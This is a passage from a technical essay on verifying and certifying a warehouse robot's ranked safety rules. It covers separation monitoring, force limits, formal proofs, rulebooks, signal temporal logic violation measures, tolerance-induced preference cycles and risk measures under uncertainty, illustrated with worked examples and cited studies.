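Suppose a shin can withstand 260 newtons in a free impact, has a stiffness of 60 newtons per millimetre, and has an effective mass of 75 kg because the worker is standing on it. The 300 kg warehouse robot could then touch it at no more than 0.14 m/s, which is far too slow for deliveries. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg could touch it at up to 0.36 m/s. The warehouse robot therefore has to rely on keeping its distance while it drives, although force limiting might work for the arm when the base is parked. Hartmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about fast applications in general.

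The limits also give whoever writes the ranking a measurable boundary for the rule against contact injury. Contact below the pain threshold could score zero, so that the robot doesn't treat brushing against a sleeve as its worst possible action.

### What researchers have proved about these functions

The rule behind separation monitoring is simple enough to prove in a few lines. Let the robot move at speed $v$ and brake at rate $a$, and let the person approach no faster than $V$. Once braking starts, the gap that the robot still needs is

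$$B(v) = \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{Vv}{a}$$

$B$ is the robot's stopping distance plus the distance the person can walk while it stops. As the robot slows, $B$ shrinks at a rate of $v + V$, and the gap between them cannot shrink faster than that. So if the gap is at least $B$ when braking begins, it stays at least $B$ until the robot stops, when $B$ is zero. Adding the distance both cover during the reaction time, plus the margins, gives the separation formula.

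A theorem prover can check this argument, but the proof needs a model of continuous motion, and such models are rare. Of the papers that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed, 12 specified the robot with differential equations and 117 with states and transitions between them. The theorem shows only that the robot will be stationary if it and the person meet, so a person can still walk into it. The result also applies to the real robot only if the assumed values are right. If oil on the warehouse floor reduced $a$ below its assumed value, the proof would still be valid but would no longer apply to that robot.

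Model checking is better suited to the logic around the formula. A model of the warehouse might give each person three states (away, in the warning field or in the protective field) and the robot four (moving, braking, stopped or restarting). The checker then searches for any sequence of events that leaves the robot moving while someone is in the protective field. It can find sequences nobody thought of beforehand, such as one that starts when a supervisor sees one worker leave and resets the robot, not noticing a second worker behind the rack.

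*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) applied this method to a robot handing an object to a person during a manufacturing task, combining model checking with simulation and experiments on a real robot. If the results disagree, the engineers know that at least one model is wrong. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes a related approach for service robots that models the people, the robots and their decisions, and uses statistical model checking to assess safety and the chance of completing the mission. Statistical model checking estimates probabilities from many simulated runs, so its results are less certain than those of an exhaustive search but closer in form to the failure rates in robot standards.

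Engineers can also have a tool generate a controller instead of checking a finished one. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) presents a method that produces controllers and formally verifies them. The controllers detect hazards, move the process to a safe state and, in some circumstances, let it resume. The tool works from an explicit list of hazards and responses, which helps an assessor, but the controller will not cover any hazard left off the list.

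Parma and colleagues recently tried to make separation monitoring less wasteful by putting the distance rule inside the motion controller. At each step, the controller predicts the smallest gap that would occur if the robot began a worst-case stop, and accepts only movements that keep this gap above a minimum. If it finds none, it brakes as hard as it can. In simulations of 15,000 seconds, an arm with standard separation monitoring completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. One of the new controllers completed 994, but it strayed well off the planned path to avoid the person, which could send an arm into a shelf. A second version kept the arm close to its path, cutting the average deviation by 63%.

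Another approach is a shield, a program that checks each movement before the robot makes it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) introduced a shield called SARA, which calculates every position that the robot and the person could reach before the robot stops. It permits contact only if the robot's energy would be below pain and injury limits. In the simplest version, the shield takes the next small step of the intended movement, adds a braking movement that brings the robot to rest, and checks whether the robot could touch the person at any point. If so, the robot continues with the last plan that passed, which already ends in a stop. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a safe plan, whatever software proposed the movement. A shield like this could run underneath a ranking of rules without needing any information about it.

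The weak point is knowing where the person is. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) combined the shield with cameras and software that learned to predict human movement. Their predicted regions were 7.6 times smaller than those based on ISO's assumed speeds, so the robot would need to stop less often. They estimated the rate of dangerous failures from how often the predictions were wrong and how often a wrong prediction would lead to contact. To find the second number, they placed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot and found four dangerous contacts in 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements. This gave an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just inside the limit for performance level d.

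The bound depends on conditions that an assessor would need to compare with the real site. In the simulation, one person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each operating hour. Doubling that time would probably push the bound above the limit. Thumm and colleagues also excluded recordings in which a body part moved faster than 2.0 m/s. They state that the number is "necessary but not sufficient" for level d. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable hardware architecture, fault detection and measures against software faults, and their system has a single channel with no backup. These limitations matter for certifying a ranking because the warehouse robot's decision module would depend on very similar cameras and predictions.

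### When a stopped robot is still dangerous

A stationary robot is dangerous if it is holding someone, but all these functions treat it as safe. An arm that has pinned a worker's hand against a table keeps it pinned after a protective stop, and cutting the power may not help. Hartmann and colleagues note that ISO now requires the arm to hold a safe position when power fails, so that it doesn't drop onto anyone below. The brakes that hold the arm up can also hold it against a person it has trapped. ISO's second part therefore has a clause on moving the robot without drive power, and the instruction handbook has to cover this too. Someone nearby has to know how to release the arm, and a worker alone on a night shift may have nobody to do it.

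A robot that helps people get dressed has a similar problem. If it stops while the person's arm is halfway into a sleeve, the person remains attached to the machine. Letting go or moving back slowly might be safer, but to choose between them the robot must detect what it is holding and which way is clear. The safety function then no longer has a single fixed response.

Stopping a balancing robot in the usual way may itself cause an accident. A four-wheeled base stays upright without power, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto whoever triggered the stop. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that the project covers humanoids, four-legged robots and other balancing machines, and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were involved. Carole Franklin, director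 of standards development at the American trade group A3, said they were aiming to publish it in about May 2028. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) confirmed in September that the standard was still unpublished.

Until then, the maker of a balancing robot has to work out what a safe state would be. The robot might crouch before cutting power, but crouching takes time, space and working software. The safety function would have to keep part of the robot running after another part had failed, which is considerably harder to certify than a brake that closes when it loses electricity.

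### A rescue that needs the robot to come close

When the warehouse worker backs towards the edge of the loading bay, the ranking requires the robot to drive into the gap, but the separation function can stop it before it gets there.

Suppose the worker is 2 metres from the edge and the robot, which is 0.8 metres wide, needs to park halfway between, 0.6 metres from the worker. A scanner with a fixed protective field of 1.19 metres would halt the robot before it got there. If the speed limit varied with distance, the robot could move forward at 0.23 m/s, but it would take more than four seconds to cover the last metre. A worker backing up at 0.5 m/s would reach the edge in four seconds, and the shrinking gap would slow the robot further. Parma and colleagues count only the part of the robot's velocity that points towards the person, so a robot crossing behind the worker would lose less speed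 under their method, though it might still arrive too late.

The requirement to stay outside the separation distance blocks the rescue. It is stricter than the rule against contact injury and applies before any of the four written rules. The decision module gave driving into the gap a score of zero on the contact-injury rule, so the written ranking permits it. The robot as built therefore follows a ranking of five rules, one of which its maker has not written down.

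There are good reasons for this. The stop has a known failure rate, whereas the prediction that the worker will fall may not have one. Suppose workers back towards the edge 1,000 times a year and five of them would fall without help. Even if the robot recognised all five and raised a false alarm in only 5% of the other cases, it would make about 55 rescue attempts, and about 50 of them would send a 300 kg machine close behind someone who was in no danger and wasn't looking. Any of these attempts could cause the injury the top rule is meant to prevent.

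The opposite case depends on severity. A fall from a loading bay can kill, while contact with a slow, padded robot might leave a bruise. If so, making 50 unnecessary approaches could be reasonable to save five lives, and a stop that prevents them all does more harm than good. The separation formula cannot settle this because it contains no term for what happens to the person if the robot stays away. The ranking alone cannot settle it either, because it does not include likelihood.

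A maker who wanted to allow the rescue could suspend the protective stop whenever the robot detected a person in danger. Standards already cover temporary suspension of protective devices, for example to let a pallet through a light curtain. But whether the stop works would then depend on the software that detects the danger. A false alarm could remove a person's protection, so the whole detection chain would have to reach the stop's performance level. The experience of Thumm and colleagues suggests that a single set of cameras is far from reaching that level.

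Switching to force limiting at close range, as Bricher and Müller do with a robot arm, avoids suspending protection. The robot slows to a speed at which contact would be harmless and carries on. This would work for a light robot, but the warehouse robot would have to slow to 0.14 m/s, which is even slower than under separation monitoring. A barrier along the edge of the loading bay would be a much better option for the warehouse. It would protect workers even when the robot is elsewhere, and it fits the three-step method.

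In the warehouse, blocking the rescue is intended and sensible. It becomes a defect if the maker sells the robot as a way to save people from falls, or if the employer leaves out the barrier because the robot has a rule about danger. The judgement would also be different if the robot's own actions had created the danger, or if no barrier could be built where it works.

The maker still needs to include the separation function in the decision module's predictions. Otherwise the module will keep choosing the drive into the gap, and the robot will stop partway without having tried anything else. Suppose the planner also offered "stop at 1.2 metres and sound the horn", with a danger score of 3. The ranking would reject it in favour of the drive, which has a predicted score of 1 but may achieve nothing because of the protective stop. If the prediction step included that stop, the drive would score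 5, and the robot would stop at 1.2 metres and sound the horn instead.

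## Writing the ranking so that it can be checked

So far the warehouse robot's ranking consists of four English sentences, plus the unwritten fifth rule that the separation function adds. A model checker cannot test software against the words "do not injure a person", so the maker first has to turn each rule into a violation measure, the function that produces the scores the decision module compares. How the maker defines these measures determines much of what the robot will do.

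### From a sentence to a number

This method comes from driverless cars. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company nuTonomy specified the way its cars should drive. The paper defines a rule as a function $r: \Xi \to \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}$, where $\Xi$ is the set of possible courses of events, including the movements of everyone nearby. If $r(x) < r(y)$, then $y$ breaks the rule more badly than $x$.

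The measure of violation matters most when the robot cannot keep the rule. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h and the measure gives 1 for any speeding and 0 for none. If a car has to speed for a moment to escape danger, slowing down again does not reduce the measured violation. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time above the limit instead, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car brakes even when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

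A measure can also stop distinguishing worse violations from milder ones past a certain point. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) defines measures for 19 driving rules, one of which requires the car to stay on the drivable area. If the measure for that rule were only how much of the car's outline lies outside the area, it would stop rising once the whole car was off the road, however much farther the car went. The paper therefore adds a term for distance.

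Whoever writes the measure for "do not injure a person by contact" has to decide whether it covers only staff, or also visitors or someone riding on the robot. Millan Blanquel (2021), in *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, simulated a car with five settings that ranked harm to its passengers and to others differently. In one scenario, the car turned left under the altruist setting to protect pedestrians, although this was more dangerous for the passengers, while under the utilitarian setting it drove straight on and harmed one person.

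The writer also has to decide whether it matters who caused the harm. The warehouse ranking separates injuring someone from failing to rescue them, but it leaves open whether it counts as a contact injury when a worker walks into the parked robot. Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this gave it more distance to brake. With a rule against collisions that were its own fault ranked above the rule against other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than under the single rule.

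The time horizon also affects the danger score. If the robot puts a crate down in a walkway and the measure covers only the next five seconds, the score is zero, even though someone may trip over the crate a minute later. A longer horizon accounts for this risk but depends on much less reliable predictions about people.

Finally, the writer has to turn many moments, and perhaps many people, into one number. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, do this in three steps for a rule about keeping clear of pedestrians:

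$$\varrho_i(t) = \max\left(0, \frac{d_1 + \eta v(t) - d_i(t)}{d_1 + \eta v_{max}}\right)^2, \qquad \rho_i = \max_t \varrho_i(t), \qquad P = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i}$$

Here $d_i(t)$ is the distance to pedestrian $i$, $v(t)$ is the car's speed, $d_1$ is a fixed clearance, $\eta$ adds clearance as speed rises, and $n$ is the number of pedestrians. The formula scores each moment, keeps the worst score for each pedestrian, and then averages over pedestrians. Because of the averaging, a close pass that scores 0.20 when a worker is alone scores only 0.14 if a second worker is standing safely at the far end of the aisle. This doesn't matter when the robot compares two routes past the same people, but it would matter if an assessor set a fixed pass mark.

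### Timed rules in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about measured quantities over time. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the gap $d$ is at least 0.5 metres". The operator $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}$ means "always between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now", and $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$ means "at some time between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now". A third operator, "until", can express a rule such as "the arm stays still until the base has stopped". *ReasonSTL* (2026) keeps its grammar small by defining "always" and "eventually" in terms of "until" and "not".

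Two rules for the warehouse robot might be

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\,(d(t) \ge 0.5) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\,(e(t) < 1 \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\text{horn})$$

The first requires a gap of at least half a metre throughout the next ten seconds. The second requires the robot to sound its horn within two seconds whenever $e$, a worker's distance from the edge of the loading bay, falls below a metre during the next minute.

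STL also measures by how much the robot breaks a rule. Each formula has a robustness, which is positive when the robot satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative when the robot breaks it. For the inequality $d \ge 0.5$, the robustness is $d - 0.5$. An "always" formula takes the lowest robustness over the period, and an "eventually" formula takes the highest. If the gap shrinks to 0.3 metres at its narrowest, the first rule has a robustness of −0.2. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the size of a negative robustness as the violation, here 0.2, and compares motions by their violations in order of priority.

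This is convenient, but it leaves some of the writer's choices to defaults. Because "always" takes the lowest value, the standard measure depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that comes too close for one second scores the same as one that stays that close for ten. Joining a distance rule and a time rule with "and" takes the smaller of a number of metres and a number of seconds, which means very little. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, counts it as an advantage of rulebooks that each rule can have its own measure. Chang and colleagues do this, using STL for most of their safety rules but plain sums for comfort and for staying near the middle of the lane.

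### Rulebooks and the order they produce

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder on them, which means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Two rules can be related in three ways, and Wongpiromsarn gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly. Staying in the drivable area and respecting the lane's direction rank equally. The safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable, meaning that neither ranks above the other and they don't rank equally.

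The order on rules produces an order on outcomes. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule $r$ with $r(x) > r(y)$, there is a higher-ranked rule $r'$ with $r'(x) < r'(y)$. So $x$ may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If every rule ranks strictly above or below every other, this is the lexicographic order that the warehouse robot uses.

Giving two rules equal rank doesn't by itself allow a trade-off between them. If the two top rules have equal rank, and $x$ does better on one and $y$ on the other, $x$ and $y$ are incomparable under the definition. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes weighted sums as the special case in which all rules have equal rank, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

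Censi and colleagues illustrate a partial order with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. The car can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the lane boundary on a shorter or a longer path. Their rulebook has "don't get blocked" at the top, "keep the path short" at the bottom, and "keep clear of obstacles" and "stay in lane" in between, unranked against each other. All three ways past the obstacle are better than stopping, and the shorter crossing is better than the longer one, but squeezing past and crossing the boundary are incomparable. Ranking lane keeping above clearance would make squeezing past the best option, and the opposite ranking would make it the shorter crossing.

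### Total or partial order

The argument for a partial order is that the people who write a specification often have no good reason to rank every pair of rules. A regulator may be confident that human safety comes first but have no view on whether a crate matters more than the robot's paintwork. Censi and colleagues think public regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability, and that manufacturers can settle the rest. Ranking every pair also takes a lot of work. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in use and estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Chang and colleagues calculate that even 19 rules allow more than $10^{35}$ possible orders, so they sort rules into groups and rank the groups.

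A robot must still choose a motion when the rulebook leaves two incomparable, so some other part of the software will pick one, perhaps by taking whichever comes first in a list. That tie-break then decides how the robot treats people, though nobody wrote it down or reviewed it. Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that any two rules either have equal rank or have one ranked above the other. When rules have equal rank, they compare motions by the larger of the rules' scores. This gives an assessor a clear test, because a motion fails if anyone can find a better one. They admit that the test may be too harsh, since a motion fails even when the alternative is only slightly better.

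For certification, it makes sense to use both a partial and a complete ranking. A regulator or customer can issue a partial order containing only the priorities they are prepared to defend. The maker then completes it, and the assessor checks that the complete ranking respects the partial one. The proof should be about the complete ranking, because the robot follows it.

### Refining a rulebook without undoing it

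Censi and colleagues proved that if $x$ is strictly better than $y$ under a rulebook, $x$ is still strictly better after any of three kinds of change to the rulebook.

1. Priority refinement adds a ranking between two rules that had none.
2. Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, using a formula that rises whenever either score rises, such as a weighted sum with positive weights.
3. Augmentation adds a new rule below all the others.

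Taking the larger of two scores, as Xiao and colleagues do, doesn't meet the condition on aggregation. A motion that scores 0.4 and 0.1 on two equally ranked rules is better than one that scores 0.4 and 0.3, but the larger score is 0.4 in both cases. The two motions therefore tie, and a lower-ranked rule may then put the worse one first.

Adding a rule is safe only at the bottom of the ranking, and a forgotten rule often belongs higher. In one of Xiao and colleagues' scenarios, the car stopped behind a parked vehicle. This broke only the lowest rule, on minimum speed, so it was correct under the ranking, though nobody wanted it. They suggest adding a rule about reaching the destination and ranking it above lane keeping. This would fix the problem by reversing some of the old preferences, so any earlier proof or review that relied on them would need repeating.

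The theorem also assumes that the violation measures stay the same. If the warehouse robot's maker keeps the order but changes one rule's measure of harm, none of the three guarantees applies.

### How one choice of wording changes the winner

Suppose a drum has leaked oil across a warehouse junction while the robot is taking a crate to the loading bay. One worker is walking towards the oil from the north aisle and would cross 6 metres of it. Three others are coming from the east aisle and would each cross 3 metres. The robot can park across either aisle before anyone arrives, but not both.

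The maker measures the second rule, on leaving people in danger, by how many metres of oil people walk across in the next 20 seconds. The rule's wording, "do not leave a person in danger that the robot could avert", doesn't specify whether to count only the worst-off person or add everyone together, so the table gives both figures. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate motion | Contact injury | Danger left, worst-off person | Danger left, everyone | Disobedience | Damage |
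|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep delivering the crate | 0 | 6 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Block the north aisle | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Block the east aisle | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The three motions tie on contact injury, so the danger rule decides. If it counts only the danger to the worst-off person, blocking the north aisle wins with a score of 3. If it adds up the danger to everyone, blocking the east aisle wins with a score of 6. The order of the rules and the English sentence are the same in both cases. A proof that the decision module follows its ranking would succeed for either version.

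The horizon can also change the result. Suppose the three workers cross their part of the oil within 8 seconds, while the lone worker reaches the oil only after 12. If the maker shortens the horizon from 20 seconds to 10, the calculation no longer includes the lone worker's crossing. Blocking the east aisle then scores zero, so the robot chooses it whichever way the rule counts people.

Chang and colleagues measured this kind of effect using 92 driving scenarios in which people had compared pairs of possible motions. They checked how often their rulebook ranked the motions the same way people did. Adding up all the moments when the car was too close to another vehicle, instead of taking the worst one, changed the rulebook's ranking in only 6 comparisons. Checking whether the car's centre, instead of its whole body, was on the correct side of the road changed it in 69. Yet overall agreement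 with people fell only from 81% to 79%. An assessor who looked only at that percentage would hardly notice the change, even though the robot would behave differently in dozens of cases.

When outcomes are uncertain, the writer also has to choose how to combine probabilities with severity. Wongpiromsarn shows that this choice can also change which option is judged best.

### Two teams and two traffic rules

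These differences also arise when competent people write down the same rule. Motional, a driverless-car developer that uses rulebooks, and Kontrol, which makes software for checking driving against traffic law, separately translated the same two Nevada traffic rules into formal ones. They used a template they had agreed on beforehand, which covered the rule's purpose and source, when it applies, and the formula with its violation measure.

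The teams used fairly similar mathematics for space and time but made different assumptions. Motional tried to capture the purpose of each law, which gave broader and stricter rules. Kontrol kept as close to the text as it could and assumed that other laws covered whatever the text left out, so its rules were narrower. Kontrol also wanted to check cars while they were driving, which affected its translation because some information isn't available until afterwards.

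One of the laws requires drivers to yield at intersections but doesn't define yielding. A strict reading keeps the second car out of the whole intersection until the first has left, while a looser one keeps it out of only the area where their paths overlap. Some versions also need software to predict where the other car will go, so two companies using different prediction software could disagree about whether a car broke the law.

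The other law looked easier because it contains numbers. A driver must signal for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district, and at least the last 300 feet elsewhere. The law sets no maximum, and neither does Kontrol's rule, so a car could signal for a mile and still comply. Motional took a maximum from other sources, so its rule would count this as a violation. The law also has no exception for a driver who has just turned onto a road and needs to turn again within 100 feet.

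The experiment shows that a shared template and precise numbers are not enough to prevent such differences, though with only two teams and two rules it can't show how often they occur. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* describes the same problem across the industry, where companies interpret ambiguous traffic laws differently and their cars behave differently as a result. "Obey staff" is vaguer than either Nevada law, so one writer might count every shouted "stop" as an order to the robot, and another only those from a supervisor.

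### Reviewing the wording before the proof

A careful colleague may not spot a bad formula by reading it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people STL specifications for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, and asked whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. People were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have been right 50% of the time.

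The errors were also dangerous, because people were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed losing plans. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. The game was artificial and most participants were not specialists, so a trained assessor may do better, but an assessor's signature on a page of formulas is still weak evidence that the formulas are correct.

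Automatic translations still need review. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) notes that engineers have begun to use language models to translate requirements into STL, and warns that the models make mistakes. Even an error-free translator would have to choose between measuring harm to the worst-off person and measuring total harm, because the English sentence doesn't specify which.

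An independent review therefore has to happen before any proof, and reviewers should do more than read the formulas. The maker can give a second team the English rules without the formulas and ask it to write its own violation measures. Both teams then score the same motions, including some that warehouse workers consider clearly right or clearly wrong. Reviewers should also look for a harmful motion that scores zero, since Siu and colleagues found that people accept formulas too readily. If the two sets of measures rank different motions best, as they would with the oil spill, the teams have to go back to the English rule and agree on what it requires.

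## Testing the ranking for cycles, conflicts and uncertain harm

Even when two teams agree on every violation measure, their ranking can work badly. The first rule may settle every choice, so the others never matter. Three options may form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If any chance of injury counts as a violation, the robot may never leave its parking bay. An engineer can find these faults by hand or with a short script, before anyone examines the decision software.

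### Why the lower rules may never count

Measures that can take any value seldom produce exact ties, so the rules below the first may never affect the robot's choice. Suppose two routes to the loading bay score 0.0031 and 0.0030 on contact injury. The robot takes the second route even if it is 20 minutes longer, although the difference may be smaller than the laser scanner's error. Censi and colleagues proved that two outcomes are equivalent under a rulebook only if they have the same score on every rule, so nearly equal scores do not count as a tie.

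Measures that cannot go below zero avoid part of the problem, because all options that fully comply with a rule tie at zero. The ties disappear when every option breaks the rule slightly. They also disappear when the software scores a rule by the probability of harm, because hardly any movement has exactly zero probability of causing harm.

Designers therefore add a tolerance. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, argue for one using the example of a house buyer who cares most about price. Hardly any such buyer would turn down a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

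### Two tolerances, one of which can go round in a circle

A designer can treat all scores below a fixed cut-off as equally good, as Bremner and colleagues did with their distance of 1.5 metres, or ignore small differences between two options anywhere on the scale. Only the first method is sure to keep the order consistent.

Suppose the first rule measures how far the robot cuts into the clear space around a person, in units of 10 centimetres, and the second measures how many minutes late it arrives.

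| Option | First rule | Second rule | First rule with a fixed cut-off of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the robot ignores differences of 1 or less on the first rule, options x and y tie on that rule, and y beats x because it is less late. Options y and z also tie on the first rule, and z beats y for the same reason. But z is 2 worse than x on the first rule, which is too much to ignore, so x beats z. Every option loses to another, so there is no best option.

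With the fixed cut-off, x and y both score 0 on the first rule and z scores 1. The order is y, then x, then z. The ranking can't contain a cycle, because an option's score on each rule doesn't depend on the other options. Rounding scores to fixed steps can't create a cycle either, for the same reason.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gave a three-option example of the same form and named the rule behind it a lexicographic semiorder. In his illustration, an employer prefers the more intelligent applicant but treats differences of up to 3 IQ points as ties, because the scores are not perfectly reliable, and breaks those ties by experience. He noted that the rule is especially appealing when the most important measure is noisy, which is the situation of a robot with imperfect sensors.

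People can apply this rule without noticing the circle. Tversky asked students to choose between gambles and picked out eight whose first choices suggested that they ignored small differences in the chance of winning. Over five weekly sessions, six of the eight made circular choices, though they said afterwards that they were almost certain their preferences were consistent. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined his data and more than 20 other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence of such circles is lacking. That dispute is about people, and a program that ignores small differences will still go round in a circle when its options have certain scores.

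When the comparisons form a circle, the robot's choice depends on how the software searches the list of options. Suppose the software keeps the best option so far and compares it with the next one. It ends with z if the list runs x, y, z, with x if the list runs z, y, x, and with y if the list runs x, z, y. A longer list can lead to a worse choice. With eleven options, each 10 centimetres closer to the person and one minute faster than the one before, the same program would accept every step and end with an option one metre inside the clear space.

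Manzini and Mariotti propose a safer procedure, which applies each rule to the whole list. It removes every option that is worse than some remaining option by more than the tolerance, then moves to the next rule. In the example, the first rule removes z and the second picks y. The procedure never keeps an option that is more than one tolerance worse than the best available on the first rule. But if the planner fails to generate x in time, nothing removes z, and the robot chooses z. The presence of x therefore changes the robot's choice from z to y, even though the robot would never choose x. An assessor who allows this kind of tolerance has to check the planner's list as well as the ranking.

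With a fixed cut-off, a small sensor error can still change the robot's choice when a score is close to the cut-off. An action that scores just above it ranks below any action that scores under it, regardless of the lower-ranked rules. But the designer can identify exactly where this happens and test there.

### Two people in danger and one within reach

Like Asimov's laws, the warehouse ranking cannot settle a conflict inside a single rule. Suppose two workers are backing towards the open edge of the loading bay, ten metres apart, and the robot can reach only one of them. If the danger measure counts the people left in danger, both rescues score 1. Both also disobey the delivery order equally, so the robot chooses by the last rule, on damage to goods and to the robot. If the path to one worker runs over a box of light bulbs, the robot will save the other worker to avoid breaking the bulbs.

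Measuring the danger to the worst-off person doesn't help the robot choose between the two workers, because one of them stays in full danger either way. Estimating how badly each worker would be hurt would usually separate them, but the difference may be only prediction error. If the robot decides again ten times a second, it could turn back and forth between the workers and reach neither.

One remedy is for the robot to keep its current target unless the other person's score is better by a clear margin. If the scores are fixed, the robot cannot cycle, because every switch has to improve the score on the same rule. But if lower rules decide when the difference is within the margin, the cycle from the previous example returns.

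The maker still has to choose a principle. The robot could go to the person it is more likely to save, the one it can reach first, or one picked at random. None of these follows from the order of the rules, so the maker has to write down its choice and let others review it.

Equally ranked rules raise a similar problem. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* ranks a car's collisions with the vehicles in front and behind equally, then combines their scores by taking the larger one. This method has the same drawback here as in Xiao and colleagues' comparison.

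### When any chance of harm counts

So far each option has had a known result, but in practice the robot has only predictions. Suppose a delivery has a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring someone by contact, and standing still has no such risk. If the robot compares options by that chance, it will always stand still and never carry a crate, even though at 150,000 deliveries a year it would injure someone only about once in 6,700 years.

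The difficulty affects every theory that gives one consideration strict priority over another. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) describes three ways to handle an action that might break the top rule, and finds fault with all of them. Zero tolerance forbids any action that has a chance of breaking the rule, so the robot never moves. Maximal tolerance gives the rule strict priority only when the violation is certain, and because hardly anything is certain, that priority would almost never apply.

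The third way gives the rule strict priority only when the probability of harm is above a threshold. Below the threshold, other considerations can outweigh it. Huemer objects that small risks add up. Two actions may each be acceptable because their risk is just below the threshold, but doing both takes the total risk above it. He applies this to criminal trials. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, they will almost certainly punish innocent people over millions of trials.

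The same arithmetic applies to a fleet of robots. Suppose the threshold is a one in 100,000 chance of injury per delivery, and each delivery carries a one in a million chance. A robot making 150,000 deliveries a year would injure someone about once every seven years. A hundred such robots would injure about 15 people a year, even though each delivery was below the threshold.

Applying the threshold separately to each person doesn't solve the problem. In Huemer's example, the limit is a 10% risk to any one innocent person. That limit forbids a soldier from shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but allows the soldier to destroy one of ten cities picked at random, which is certain to kill a million innocent people.

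### Four ways to score an uncertain violation

Wongpiromsarn builds thresholds into rulebooks by giving each rule a risk measure, which is a formula that turns the possible violations and their probabilities into one number. The main choices are:

- Expected violation, the average weighted by probability.
- Worst case, the highest violation in any scenario the model includes.
- Value at risk, the level that the violation stays at or below with a stated probability, such as 99%. With a cut-off of zero this becomes a probability threshold, because the rule is satisfied if the chance of any violation is at most 1%.
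- Conditional value at risk, or tail risk, which is the average over the worst cases, such as the worst 1%.

Each rule $r$ also gets a cut-off $\gamma_r$. If $\rho_r(\tau)$ is the risk of motion $\tau$ under that rule, the new score is

$$r_{risk}(\tau) = \max\{\rho_r(\tau) - \gamma_r,\ 0\}$$

Every motion whose risk is at or below the cut-off scores zero, so lower-ranked rules can decide among them. If no motion meets the cut-off, the robot picks the one that exceeds it least. Each motion again gets its own score on each rule, so the result is an ordinary rulebook and cannot produce a cycle.

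The choice of risk measure can matter as much as the order of the rules. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 m/s with pedestrians beside the road 25 metres ahead. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that a pedestrian steps out. Some pedestrians take braking as an invitation to cross, so the chance rises to 1% if the car brakes gently and 2% if it brakes hard. The violation is measured as the square of the speed at impact.

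| Motion | Chance of collision | Expected violation | Worst case | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | 22.5 |
| Brake gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed, move 1 m sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Braking gently has almost eight times the expected violation of keeping speed. In the worst case, braking gently is better because the impact is slower. By tail risk, the better action depends on the cutoff. Keeping speed is better over the worst 1% of cases, but gentle braking is better over the worst 0.1%, where it scores 175 and keeping speed scores 225.

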